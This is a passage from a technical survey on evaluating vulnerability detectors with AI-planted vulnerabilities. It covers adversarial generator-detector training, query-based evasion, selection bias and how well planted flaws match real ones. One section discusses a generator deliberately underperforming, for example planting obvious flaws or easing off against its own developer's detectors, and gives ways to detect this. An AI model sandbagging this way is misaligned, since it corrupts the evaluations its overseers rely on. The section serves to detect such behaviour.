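An attacker trained against one opponent can do poorly against others. In *GPT-Red*'s main method, attackers and defenders trained together, and later attackers were better against nearly every version of the defender. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it improved mainly against the defender it had trained with and did worse against others. In another experiment, with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the other eight. Planting vulnerabilities is a different task, so an attacker's results may vary more or less between opponents.

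Letting a generator query a detector can make comparisons with other detectors unfair. Suppose detector X misses 20 percent of a generator's drafts. If the generator may write five independent drafts and submit one that X misses, it will evade X 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The evasion rate more than triples, though X has not changed. A detector Y that also misses 20 percent of drafts, but whose mistakes are unrelated to X's, would still miss only 20 percent of the submitted samples. To rank X and Y, the organiser should let the generator query neither of them, or give it the same number of queries against each and score each on the resulting samples. Allowing queries against X alone is appropriate for estimating how X would do against an attacker who can practise on it.

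A generator can also adapt without training, by keeping notes between rounds. Pahwa and colleagues ran 36 rounds of such a game, 20 of them with a confirmed vulnerability. The evasion rate was 33 percent in the first twelve rounds, 71 percent in the next twelve and 29 percent in the last twelve. A generator with a constant evasion rate of 45 percent would produce swings at least this large in 28 percent of simulated games, so the swings are weak evidence that the attacker pulled ahead and the defender then caught up.

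### Training both sides with exploits as the judge

*Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection* proposes to train a generator and a detector against each other but has no results yet. Pahwa and colleagues at Amazon published a full experiment in October 2026.

Before training, the researchers collected places in real web applications where a known type of weakness could occur. A place qualified only if a prepared exploit worked on a weakened version of the application and failed on the original. The main experiment used 60 such places in Grimoire, a bookmark manager written in TypeScript.

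In each round, the generator gets an ordinary development task, a weakness type, and one of these places. In 70 percent of rounds it must plant that type of weakness, and in the other 30 percent it must make a similar edit that adds no weakness.

A program then applies the edit, builds the application, runs its tests, checks that the development task still works and runs the exploit. The generator's reward is

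F × (1 − q),

where F is 1 if the edit passes every check and 0 otherwise, and q is the average confidence that four detectors place in the correct answer. For a vulnerable edit, the exploit has to work. For a clean edit, none of the prepared exploits may work. In an example from the paper, four detectors give a planted vulnerability confidences of 0.81, 0.62, 0.74 and 0.55. Their average is 0.68, so the generator earns 0.32. If the edit had broken a test, it would have earned nothing, however confused the detectors were.

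The same formula applies to clean edits, where the generator gets a higher reward if the detectors wrongly suspect a vulnerability. This gives the detectors practice on harmless code that looks dangerous. The detectors' reward weights vulnerable and clean code equally and includes a penalty meant to keep false alarms below 10 percent.

Labelling edits by running the exploit gave different results from static analysis. In a check of 600 edits, a static analyser flagged 18.3 percent of the edits that no exploit could trigger. If the analyser had supplied the labels, the generator could have earned rewards for vulnerabilities that nobody could exploit.

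Four generators and four detectors train together, each a small modification of the same seven-billion-parameter model. In each round, two generators receive the same place, task and opponents, and each gets credit for doing better than the other. The difficulty of the round cancels out, as it does when two detectors search the same samples. Comparing each player instead with an average over different rounds made the final detector 2.3 points less accurate.

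Every 50 rounds, the system replaces the weakest player on each side with a variation on stronger players. It also favours players that differ from the rest, which keeps a side from settling on one strategy. Without this selection, 5 of 12 training runs collapsed, compared with 1 of 12 with it.

The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing would score 50 percent.

| Detector | Training application | Four unseen applications |
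|---|---|---|
| Original small model | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| After supervised training on known vulnerabilities | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| After training one generator and one detector together | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| After the full method | 87.0% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with notes from earlier rounds | 71.2% | 60.4% |

The full method beats supervised training by 5.5 points on the unseen applications, and most of that gain depends on the generator continuing to improve. A detector trained against a fixed generator reached 60.8 percent, only 1.5 points above supervised training.

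A score of 64.8 percent is still modest, and part of it may come from shallow clues. A simple program that looked at the size of each edit and at added or removed conditions and security checks scored 57.9 percent, beating guessing by about half as much as the detector did. The detector's lead over this program is larger on a stricter measure, which counts a vulnerable edit and its clean partner only if both are judged correctly. The detector got 41.0 percent of these pairs right and the program got 11.8 percent, so shallow clues don't explain the whole result.

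Much of the small model's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 probably comes from practice on this kind of test, so the lead doesn't show that the small model is a better security reviewer in general. The lead fell from 15.8 points on the training application to 4.4 points on the others.

Pahwa and colleagues trained a separate agent, based on a nine-billion-parameter model, to search whole codebases. They tested it on 172 real security advisories from the VulnGym benchmark, none of which appeared in its training. The agent had to identify where outside input enters the program and where the program uses it unsafely, each to within five lines. It found 23 of the 172 after the full method, 10 after supervised training and 7 with neither. Training on planted vulnerabilities therefore helped it find real ones, but it still missed 87 percent. It found one of the 31 hardest advisories, while the strongest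 published agent found seven.

### Why rising rewards can mislead

A detector's training reward measures how well it does against the current generator. Suppose the generator keeps planting the same kind of SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker change a database query. The detector learns to recognise that pattern, and its reward rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but it may be no better at finding anything else. The reward curve would look the same if the detector had improved at finding vulnerabilities in general.

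A success rate can also stay flat while both sides improve. In *Peer Pressure*, the generators' evasion rate against the current detectors stayed at about 14 percent throughout training because both sides improved at about the same pace. Pahwa and colleagues measured this improvement by testing each side against opponents saved at the start. The generators' evasion rate against the initial detectors rose from 19 to 37 percent, and the detectors' balanced accuracy against the initial generators rose from 62 to 89 percent.

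An organiser who trains players in a game should therefore keep a fixed set of old opponents and at least one opponent from outside the training run. Testing against old opponents also shows whether a player has forgotten skills it learned earlier. The final detector caught 94.2 percent of the vulnerabilities that had escaped its earlier versions.

### Bias from keeping only hard samples

When detectors find most of the samples, an organiser may want to discard the easy ones. Using only some of the detectors under comparison to identify the easy samples puts those detectors at an unfair disadvantage.

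Suppose four detectors each find 60 percent of 1,000 vulnerabilities, and their mistakes are unrelated. Three of them form a panel, and the organiser keeps only the vulnerabilities that at least two of the three missed, which leaves about 352. Each panel member found 96 of these, a recall of 27 percent. The fourth detector, which had no part in the selection, still finds 60 percent. All four are equally good, but the fourth's published score would be 33 points higher.

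The gap is smaller in practice because detectors tend to miss the same hard vulnerabilities. Li measured the effect on two benchmarks by drawing many random panels of models and keeping the items the panels did badly on. The table shows how many points a model lost because its own answers had helped select the items.

| Benchmark | Panel of 8 models | Largest panel |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programming tasks) | 4.07 points | 0.39 points (96 models) |
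| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 6.48 points | 1.03 points (64 models) |

If the organiser scores the same answers that selected the items, being on the panel can never raise a model's score. The model's answer changes the selection only when the other models' answers leave an item right at the threshold. The organiser then keeps the item if the model failed it and drops it if the model solved it.

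Running the model again doesn't completely remove the bias. When panel members answered the programming tasks in a different prompt format, the loss was still about a third as large. Li also found that when four of a panel's eight members came from one model family, other models from that family that weren't on the panel lost 0.66 points compared with their scores under more varied panels.

A similar pattern appears in MMLU-Pro, a published benchmark that excludes questions more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li found 36 pairs of models whose order clearly reversed between the original questions and the ones MMLU-Pro kept. In all 36, the model that fell behind was derived from one of two Llama 2 models, and four of the eight models used to filter the questions came from that family. The benchmark's makers also reviewed the questions after filtering them, so the choice of filtering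 models may not be the only cause of the reversals.

Heavy filtering can also leave too little difference between models' scores. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that on two filtered language tests, all models scored between about 35 and 45 percent, so a few answers could change their ranking. The Deception Benchmark's selection against leading models could have disadvantaged those models in both ways.

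The safest choice is to keep every valid sample and report recall separately for easy and hard ones, with difficulty measured by outside detectors. If the organiser has to discard samples, models from half of the developers can choose which ones, and models from the other half can compete. Li notes that this removes the effect of a model's own vote, but that some bias might remain if models from different developers are related. Whatever the method, the organiser should publish the panel, the rule and each panel member's results, so readers can see which scores the selection may have lowered.

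### Refusals and weak effort

All of these comparisons assume that the generator tries to plant what the organiser requested. Many models refuse some security requests, and how the organiser counts refusals changes the detector's score. Suppose the organiser requests 100 vulnerabilities, and the generator refuses 30 and plants 70. If the detector finds 56 of those 70, its recall on the planted vulnerabilities is 80 percent. Counting the refusals as successes for the detector would give 86 percent, although the detector never saw any code in those cases.

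Even the 80 percent may be too high if the generator refused the most serious requests and those vulnerabilities would have been the hardest to find. If the detector would have found only 12 of the missing 30, its recall on all 100 would have been 68 percent. The organiser should report the number of requests, refusals, failed attempts and valid samples for each vulnerability type. A type with many refusals needs another generator. In some experiments, Wallace and colleagues used an internal "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse, as the attacker.

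A generator may also try and fail. When Pahwa and colleagues skipped the supervised training that normally comes first, only 6 percent of the generator's edits passed all the checks, mostly because the edits didn't fit the existing code or didn't compile. With that training, 70 percent passed. In the 36-round game, which used a stronger model, the checker found no new vulnerability in 3 of the 23 rounds that required one.

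Deliberate weak effort is harder to recognise. A model could plant real vulnerabilities and list them accurately, but choose obvious ones when it is able to plant subtle ones. Every detector would then have high recall. This table gives the usual signs of each problem and an experiment that can help distinguish them.

| Problem | What appears in the data | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Missing samples or unchanged code, often for particular vulnerability types | Request a harmless edit of the same size |
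| Lack of skill | Failed builds, broken tests and phantom entries, especially in large programs | Use simpler host code or allow more attempts |
| Deliberate weak effort | Valid samples that outside detectors find easily at every difficulty setting | Change the stated purpose, or train the generator briefly |

If a model can make a harmless edit to a program but fails when asked to add a vulnerability, the program's size was not the obstacle. If a generator's evasion rate rises sharply when the prompt no longer mentions an evaluation, lack of ability can't explain the earlier, lower rate, because the model is the same. A large rise after training on a few examples also suggests that the model already had the skill, though the examples may have taught it something new.

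No single result proves whether a model did badly on purpose. A model that plants easy vulnerabilities may have misunderstood the word "hard", and code that doesn't compile may be deliberate. The organiser can at least check whether the difficulty setting works. In Terry's game, for example, outside detectors should miss more vulnerabilities at the hard level than at the easy one.

The full table of pairs can reveal whether a generator tries less hard against detectors from its own developer. Its evasion rates against them would be lower than the players' ratings predict. Similar training could produce the same pattern, since a model may recognise the kinds of flaws it would write itself. To distinguish these explanations, the organiser can run the generator with and without the detector's name in the prompt. If the evasion rate changes, the generator is reacting to the name; otherwise, similar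 training is the likelier explanation.

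## Testing whether planted vulnerabilities resemble real ones

How well a game predicts a detector's performance on real software depends on how closely the planted vulnerabilities resemble the ones programmers introduce by accident. If they differ too much, the game can be a poor guide even with an accurate manifest, no leaks and several strong generators.

Planted vulnerabilities can resemble real ones in three senses. The edits that introduce them may be similar in size, location and type. The planted vulnerabilities may be as hard to find as real ones. Detectors may also rank in the same order on both, even if their scores on the planted ones are higher or lower.

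A benchmark can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose detector X finds 90 percent of the planted vulnerabilities and 70 percent of the real ones, while Y finds 80 and 60 percent. The planted vulnerabilities are easier to find than the real ones, but the benchmark still ranks the better detector first. Now suppose X finds 80 percent of the planted vulnerabilities and 70 percent of the real ones, while Y finds 70 and 80 percent. Both sets are equally hard on average, but the benchmark ranks the worse detector first. Comparing how planted and real vulnerabilities look can't show whether they are equally hard to find or rank detectors the same way, because two edits of the same size can differ in how hard their code is to reach.

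### Planted bugs that were easier to find

The largest test of difficulty, *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021), used fuzzers, not language models. It ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets, using 83.5 years of processor time. Most of the bugs were planted with LAVA or an extended version of it, and LAVA's lead author was on the team.

Three of the programs also contained at least 50 native bugs that other people had already reported. In those programs, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs and none of the native ones.

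Bundt and colleagues attribute the difference to where the bugs are. They define a program's main path as the jumps between blocks of code that fuzzers typically discover within an hour. About 85 percent of the planted bugs were at most one jump away from this path. In `file`, a program that identifies file types, every planted bug was that close. A fuzzer had to get through at least two functions off the main path to reach two of the native bugs in `file`.

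LAVA plants its bugs along the path that an ordinary input takes through the program, and a fuzzer also reaches that code quickly. The effort needed to find a bug grows roughly linearly near that path and exponentially farther away.

The score of zero exaggerates the gap, though. All 17 native bugs in the network tool tcpdump that had a known triggering input needed command-line options that the experiment didn't use, so no fuzzer could have found them. Most of the native bugs were also visible only with a memory checker, which the team had left off. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four native bugs in `file`. These programs had also been through years of security testing, which removes the easy native bugs.

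The experiment can't show whether planted bugs give a correct ranking of fuzzers, because the fuzzers all scored zero on native bugs and so can't be ranked on them. Results from the fuzzer AFL give some reason to doubt it. AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs on its own and 655 when the team gave it a list of constants from the compiled program. Many LAVA bugs trigger on one exact value, which the list contains. Native bugs usually depend on more complicated conditions, so the list would probably help much less with them.

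*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) offers a more tightly controlled comparison, using hardware designs. Twelve language models reviewed 42 designs written in Verilog. Each design had a correct version, one with a mistake that a language model had made while writing it, and one in which a program had deliberately changed one operator. The models missed the accidental bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6 percent) and the deliberate one in 9 of 504 (1.8 percent). They wrongly rejected the correct version about equally often in both comparisons, 22 and 21 percent of the time.

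Because the designs are the same, differences in the surrounding program can't explain the result. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator stands out as a single oddity, while an accidental bug is part of code written to look right. None of these bugs is specifically a security flaw, and the accidental ones were written by models rather than people. A language model that plants subtle vulnerabilities may produce bugs that are more like the accidental ones than the changed operators.

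The real set needs checking as carefully as the planted one. In an earlier version of the hardware test, with 120 designs, six modules counted as buggy were correct and failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. These six made up half of all the bugs counted as missed.

### Artificial vulnerabilities that were harder to repair

Garg and Degiovanni (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, got the opposite result. They gave 14 language models a Java function, told them it contained a vulnerability, and asked for a repaired version. A repair counted if the program compiled and passed the tests that had exposed the vulnerability. Between them, the models repaired 8 of the 15 real vulnerabilities (53 percent) but only 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24 percent).

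Researchers created the artificial vulnerabilities by using CodeBERT, a small language model, to alter the officially fixed code in thousands of ways. They kept the roughly 4 percent of alterations that made the same tests fail in the same way as the original vulnerability. In one real case, an attacker could use `..` in a web address to reach a forbidden directory. The official fix checks the finished address for `..`. The artificial version applies the same check to the wrong variable, so the safeguard seems to be in place already when a model is asked to repair the code.

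Memorization may also have helped the models with the real cases. Most of these cases have public records from 2013 to 2019, so the models could have seen the fixes in training. For one encryption flaw, all 14 models produced exactly the two changed lines of the official fix. This is consistent with memorization, although the fix is also fairly standard.

The gap of 29 percentage points is uncertain. Its margin of error would be about 28 points if the cases were independent, but they aren't, because 28 of the 41 artificial vulnerabilities are variations on only four originals. No model repaired any of the 17 variations on two of those originals. Without these 17, the repair rate for artificial vulnerabilities rises to 10 of 24, or 42 percent.

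The models' rankings on the real and artificial sets were only loosely related. The rank correlation, calculated from the published counts, is 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With 14 models, the true value could plausibly be from about −0.1 to 0.8. Most models repaired between four and six of the real vulnerabilities, so one more success could move a model several places.

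### Why no single correction factor works

The three experiments imply very different ratios between scores on real and planted vulnerabilities, so multiplying a score on planted vulnerabilities by a fixed number would not reliably predict the score on real ones.

| Experiment | What counts as success | Planted | Real | Real divided by planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundt and colleagues, three programs | A fuzzer triggers the bug | 76% | 0% | 0 |
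| Mahmud, same designs | A model calls the module buggy | 98.2% | 94.4% | 0.96 |
| Garg and Degiovanni | At least one model repairs the function | 24% | 53% | 2.2 |

Part of the difference comes from the task. A fuzzer has to reach the bug, while a model repairing a function is given the faulty code, so the bug's distance from the main path doesn't matter for the model. The tools also differ, since a model may have memorized a published fix and a fuzzer can't. The planting method matters too, because LAVA adds a bug to code that is easy to reach, while CodeBERT's alterations leave a safeguard that looks right but doesn't work.

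Real vulnerabilities aren't all alike either. Bugs that survived years of fuzzing are harder for fuzzers to find than a random sample of programmers' mistakes would be. Any set of known vulnerabilities contains only those that somebody found, and Bundt and colleagues warn that such a set can favour tools similar to the ones that found them. An evaluator therefore has to measure the gap between planted and real vulnerabilities for the particular generator, task and kind of software.

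### Detectors on whole projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* reports how detectors did outside planted tests, in two settings. In the first, they searched C, C++ and Java projects with 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types. In the second, they searched recent versions of 24 active projects or parts of projects, whose vulnerabilities were unknown. The table compares two general coding agents, Codex (with GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6), with the static analyser CodeQL.

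| | Codex | Claude Code | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities found, of 265 | 165 (62%) | 192 (72%) | 37 (14%) |
| Warnings on the active projects | 44 | 131 | 6,874 |
| Share of inspected warnings that were false | 20% | 79% | 85% |

Claude Code found more of the known vulnerabilities, but about four fifths of its warnings on the active projects were false. Codex raised a third as many warnings, and 35 of them were correct, compared with 28 of Claude Code's. A test that measures only recall would rank Claude Code first despite its additional false alarms.

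Two things could distort these figures. The known vulnerabilities were public, so the agents may have remembered some of them, and their recall may be too high. Codex also judged whether the warnings, including its own, were true. People checked 621 of its judgements and agreed with 94 percent of them, but that figure combines all the tools.

The reasons for the misses are useful to anyone planting vulnerabilities. Codex missed 44 of the C and C++ vulnerabilities. In 40 of those cases, it either didn't recognise what one of the project's own functions does or didn't look at where the project uses it. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents overlooked the project's own function for allocating memory, so they didn't notice that the program never released the memory. When the researchers supplied a list of such functions, recall on memory leaks rose from 68 to 90 percent for Codex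 and from 80 to 96 percent for Claude Code.

A generator that writes one short file with familiar library calls removes this difficulty, so its vulnerabilities may be of the right type but still much too easy to find.

### Comparing the edits with real fixes

The easiest check is to compare planted edits with reversed security fixes, since reversing a real fix gives roughly the edit that would introduce the vulnerability. The evaluator can compare the number of changed lines, functions and files, the length of the surrounding file, the number of calls between outside input and the faulty line, and the mix of CWE types.

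The baseline for this test, as in the comparison by Lbath and colleagues, is how much two collections of real fixes differ from each other. If planted edits differ from real fixes by much more than that, the planting is probably unusual in some way.

Small samples make this check too easy to pass. With 30 planted edits and 30 real ones, the usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a difference only if the distance between the two distributions is above about 0.35. With 300 of each, the threshold is about 0.11. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect made-up citations, has the same problem with its 108 real examples and acknowledges that this kind of test can't distinguish "similar" from "insufficient data".

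An equivalence test is stricter. The evaluator first decides how large a difference would be acceptable, then checks that the measured difference, with its full margin of error, stays within that limit. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of 1,000 planted vulnerabilities and 74 percent of 50 real ones. The measured difference is 6 percentage points with a margin of about 12, so the true difference could be zero or as large as 18 points. If the measured difference stayed at 6 points, the evaluator would need about 750 real vulnerabilities to show that the true difference is below 10.

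The easiest difference to correct is in the mix of vulnerability types. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of missing settings and 50 percent of authorisation flaws. If 80 percent of the planted vulnerabilities are missing settings and the rest are authorisation flaws, its recall is 86 percent. If only 30 percent of the real ones are missing settings and the rest are authorisation flaws, the same detector would find about 64 percent of them. Reweighting by type corrects for this, but it assumes that a planted authorisation flaw is as hard to find as a real one.

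### Whether anyone can tell them apart

Another check is to mix planted and real vulnerabilities and ask people or a program to sort them. For *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience labelled ordinary bugs as real or synthetic, and 55 percent of their 377 answers were correct. The margin of error is about five points, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also finds no evidence that experts can reliably recognise its planted bugs.

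People may miss patterns that a program would find, so the evaluator should also train a classifier to tell planted vulnerabilities from real ones. It should be trained on some projects and tested on others, since otherwise it may only learn to recognise the projects. Its accuracy should again be compared with the accuracy achieved when separating two collections of real vulnerabilities. If accuracy is 75 percent for planted versus real vulnerabilities and 70 percent for the two real collections, the planted ones are not very unusual.

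Some signs that a bug was planted are obvious. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) found that some buggy code in the DebugBench collection has variable names and values that mention the bug, such as the variable `unclosedString`. Other signs, such as the sudden changes of style that Pushkar warns about, are less obvious.

The bugs used for comparison must also be ones that programmers introduced by accident. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* uses 40 examples from DebugBench to test whether its results carry over to naturally occurring bugs, but it also describes DebugBench as synthetic. Agreement between two sets of planted bugs is weaker evidence of realism than agreement between planted bugs and programmers' own mistakes.

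A vulnerability can also keep its mechanism while its surroundings change. In *GraftyVul* (Ram, Horner and colleagues, 2026), models took vulnerabilities that the security company Nullify had found in its clients' software and recreated them in open-source programs. People matched a recreated vulnerability to its original 59.5 percent of the time, about six times the chance rate. A program that compared descriptions of the two picked the right original first in 16 percent of cases, compared with 0.47 percent by chance. These results are good evidence that the mechanism often survives the move. They don't measure how hard the vulnerabilities are to find, and moving one from a large private codebase to a smaller program could well make it easier to find. The originals also came from static analysis, so the collection leans towards flaws that such tools can detect.

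If a classifier can tell planted vulnerabilities from real ones, the evaluator can check whether this affects the score. If a detector finds 90 percent of the planted vulnerabilities that the classifier labels as planted and 70 percent of those that the classifier labels as real, the unrealistic samples are probably raising recall. If the detector finds 80 percent of both groups, the classifier may be using something harmless, such as the layout of comments.

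### Comparing rankings on real vulnerabilities

The most direct check is to run the same detectors on a small set of confirmed real vulnerabilities that became public after the detectors' training ended. The detectors need the same tools and instructions as in the planted test.

Suppose six detectors search 200 planted vulnerabilities and 40 real ones:

| Detector | Recall on planted | Rank | Found of 40 real | Rank |
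|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 1 | 22 | 2 |
| B | 88% | 2 | 24 | 1 |
| C | 81% | 3 | 18 | 4 |
| D | 77% | 4 | 20 | 3 |
| E | 70% | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| F | 62% | 6 | 14 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (k × (k² − 1)),

where k is the number of detectors and d is the difference between a detector's two ranks. Every detector here moves by one place, so Σd² is 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/210, or 0.83.

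A random order would agree this strongly only 3 percent of the time. But an approximate 95 percent interval for ρ runs from about 0.05 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. The result is also fragile, because finding 23 real vulnerabilities instead of 20 would move D up to second place and lower ρ to 0.66.

More real vulnerabilities would make each detector's position more certain, but the correlation would stay imprecise with only six detectors. Comparing the detectors in pairs is often more useful. Here, 12 of the 15 pairs have the same order on both sets, and the three pairs that switch order are all less than ten points apart on the planted set. An evaluator could reasonably conclude that A and B are better than E and F, and leave the order of A and B open.

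If each real vulnerability has a planted counterpart, the evaluator can also check whether the harder real ones have harder counterparts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on evaluation, suggests that 20 to 50 human-written items are enough to check whether their difficulty matches that of synthetic ones, and recommends requiring a correlation above 0.8. The lower end of that range is optimistic, because with 20 pairs a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value of about 0.55.

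### Correcting a planted score with a small real set

Prediction-powered inference combines a large planted set, which gives a precise estimate that may be wrong, with a small real set, which gives an unbiased estimate with a wide margin of error. Stanford AIMS Lab presents it for cases where a cheap judge has scored many items and a person has scored a few of them. The average of the judge's scores gives a first estimate, and the items scored by both show how far off it is.

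To use this for planted vulnerabilities, each planted one needs a real counterpart. Suppose a security company has found 400 vulnerabilities in its clients' private code and recreates each in an open-source program, as in GraftyVul. An outside evaluator can test a detector on all 400 copies. The clients allow a test on only 40 of the originals, which the evaluator chooses at random. Let p be 1 if the detector finds a copy and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the same for the original. With N copies and n originals, the estimated recall on all the originals is

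(1/N) × Σp + (1/n) × Σ(r − p),

where the second sum covers only the n pairs.

Suppose the detector finds 320 of the 400 copies, or 80 percent. On the 40 pairs, it does as follows:

| | Finds the original | Misses the original |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the copy | 30 | 4 |
| Misses the copy | 0 | 6 |

It found 34 of these 40 copies (85 percent) and 30 of their originals (75 percent), so the correction is −10 points. The estimated recall on all 400 originals is 80 − 10, or 70 percent. The 40 originals alone would have given 75 percent, but the copies show that this sample was slightly easier than average.

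The margin of error is

1.96 × √(var(p)/N + var(r − p)/n).

Here var(p) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and var(r − p) is 0.09, so the margin is about 10 points. With the 40 originals alone, it would be about 13, so adding the copies helps about as much as testing another 30 originals.

This works only if the detector tends to find or miss a copy and its original together. Suppose the detector had again found 34 copies and 30 originals, but found nine copies without their originals and five originals without their copies. The estimate would still be 70 percent, but the margin would grow to about 18 points, wider than if the copies were ignored. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) mentions a related method, GESPI, which has a safeguard against relying too heavily on poor synthetic data.

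The 40 pairs also have to represent the other 360. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) lists as one of the method's assumptions that the small and large sets come from the same distribution. If the clients allow tests only on their oldest or simplest programs, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

Most planted vulnerabilities have no real counterpart. An evaluator could still correct the recall on the planted set by subtracting the average gap between the two sets, but if the sets are unrelated, the result is just the recall on the real set, so the planted set adds no information. For example, if a detector finds 80 percent of the planted vulnerabilities and 65 percent of the real ones, the corrected score is 80 − 15, or 65 percent.

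The method fits more naturally where a model and a person have judged the same findings. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Codex judged 6,442 warnings and called 546 true, or 8.5 percent. From human checks, the researchers estimate that about 98.2 percent of the labels are correct, so roughly 119 are wrong. If all the errors went in one direction, the actual share of true warnings could be as low as 6.6 percent or as high as 10.3 percent. The second term of the formula would correct the 8.5 percent using the direction of the errors in the checked sample.

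When an evaluator has no real data for a new detector, they may be able to use earlier detectors to estimate how much lower its recall is on real vulnerabilities than on planted ones. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* uses past tasks in this way. Suppose the recall of five earlier detectors was 8, 12, 15, 19 and 26 points lower on real vulnerabilities, and a new detector finds 85 percent of the planted ones. There is then about a two in three chance that its recall on real ones is between 59 and 77 percent, because each of the six detectors is equally likely to have the smallest or the largest gap. This holds only if the new detector is comparable to the others. If its developer trained it on samples from the generator that made the planted vulnerabilities, its gap is likely to be larger than any of the five.
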